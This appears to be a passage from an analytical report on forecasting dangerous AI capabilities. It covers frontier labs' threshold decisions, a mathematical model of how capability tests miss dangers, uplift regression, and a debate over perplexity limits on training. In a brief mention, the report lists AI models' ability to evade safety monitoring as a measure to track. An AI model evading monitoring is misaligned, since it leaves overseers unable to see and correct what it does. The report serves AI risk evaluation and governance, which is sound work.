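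The same report names sudden change with scale as a limitation of its assessment of misaligned models. This expresses specification uncertainty in words rather than as a probability. In describing its early guidelines for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), OpenAI calls such cases something to aim for. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its main safety framework, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases.

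In practice, both companies have acted before they were certain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards on 18 August 2026, when the company had only preliminary evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Waiting for confirmation, which came two weeks later, would have left the model under weaker safeguards until then. The new monitoring has a large overhead, which Constantin puts at about 20% of compute.

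Anthropic has acted on a forecast. Its policy sets a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing is about the direction of the company's research and the documentation is about a single model.

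METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, the warning came almost four months late. None of these statements gives a probability, so nobody can later check whether the companies' judgements were well calibrated.

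### When the tests themselves miss the danger

The calculations so far assume that tests measure a model's ability correctly on average. If they tend to miss dangerous abilities, the scores are too low and a buffer based on them is too small. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*.

They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, y. A model has a true level y_t, which rises over time, and evaluators estimate it by the most severe danger that any test detects, ŷ. A test for a danger above the true level always fails, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The function r(y), the test sensitivity, describes how good the tests are at detecting danger around level y. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level ŷ is

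F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrated from ŷ to y_t

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between that level and the true level. The estimate stays below ŷ only if they all miss.

If the sensitivity is 2 at every level, the estimate is on average half a unit too low. When a model has just reached a threshold, the tests have no chance of detecting the crossing, because no test lies between the threshold and the model's true level. The chance of detection rises to 50% when the model is 0.35 units past the threshold, and to 95% at 1.5 units.

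Now suppose the threshold is at level 5 and there are no tests between levels 5 and 6. When the model reaches level 6, the estimate still averages 4.5, so the bias has grown from half a unit to one and a half. The chance of detecting the crossing doesn't reach 50% until level 6.35. Throughout the gap, the estimated danger level would stay just below the threshold, and evaluators might take this as evidence of a plateau.

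We can also use the formula to set a buffer. To have a 95% chance of raising the alarm by the time a model reaches the threshold, we have to set the alarm level 1.5 units below it. If the tests have a one-unit gap just below the threshold, the buffer has to be 2.5 units.

Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the testing budget between tests close to the most dangerous level found so far and tests for much more severe dangers. The first kind keeps the estimate of danger up to date, and the second limits how late a warning can come if capabilities advance faster than expected. They also warn that competition between companies could discourage investment in tests or prevent anyone from acting on the results.

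The model makes strong assumptions, such as putting all dangers on one scale, when a real AI model can be good at hacking and poor at biology. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that test sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately, and it would be hardest to measure for severe dangers that no AI model has yet shown. But the direction of error the model assumes is probably right for most capability tests, because weak elicitation makes an AI model look less capable than it is. If elicitation is equally weak for every AI model in a ladder, the whole trend is too low, and fitting it more precisely doesn't help.

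### Predicting uplift instead of measuring it

The regression in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* is a way to raise an alarm between expensive human trials. It predicts the uplift ratio U, which is how well people do at a harmful task with AI divided by how well they do without it:

U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

Each BM is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each coefficient β is estimated from earlier human trials. The choice of benchmarks can depend on the danger being forecast. A forecast for biological weapons might use graduate biology exams, while one for hacking might use programming tests and exercises in writing exploits.

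There are currently too few trials to estimate the coefficients. The paper's review of public studies gives uplift ratios on a virus-reconstruction task of 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A formula with three benchmarks could generally fit these three results exactly, so its error couldn't be estimated. Pooling studies wouldn't add much, because they used different tasks and scoring methods, and several reported no ratio. Even with more trials, a forecaster would be extrapolating, because the paper's example of a dangerous uplift is a ratio of 5 and the highest ratio in its review is 2.5.

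It would be safer to use the upper end of a prediction interval when deciding whether the predicted uplift is high enough to call for a new human trial, since a poorly estimated formula could give a low prediction by chance. The paper calls for forecasting tools that report their uncertainty, but the proposed formula doesn't yet include an uncertainty estimate.

### Should developers set limits on perplexity?

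In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits to AI progress based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes his central argument that surprising new capabilities mainly come from better compression of data, which perplexity measures. Pachocki expects more of these capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that "we may not be testing for them today".

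Pachocki is most concerned about specification uncertainty in the step from loss to capabilities. A developer can't fit a curve to a capability that nobody has thought to test. A limit on loss doesn't require such a curve, and loss varies little between training runs and follows a fairly steady trend. But someone still has to decide where to set the limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

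Kaplan replied in December that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. His main objection also concerns specification uncertainty, but he stresses a missing variable, reinforcement learning. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but their general capability scores were 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A loss limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

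Kaplan concludes that loss gives a "lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer making a safety decision needs the upper bound, which is the most the model might be able to do. A limit on pretraining alone could also lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. Ivanov estimates that capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress for open-weight models, but is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models.

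Measuring perplexity raises further problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token, so the same limit would be stricter for Anthropic. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, argues that a company could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, which adds some inference uncertainty.

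Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: general capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would have caught o3, but a developer can take them only once the model exists. A developer can forecast pretraining loss before a run and check it during the run, so a limit on it allows the developer to stop early.

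Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for their own AI research. This would make late measurement less harmful by giving evaluators time to test the finished model before it could help to build the next one. It would not protect against a model that caused harm during training.
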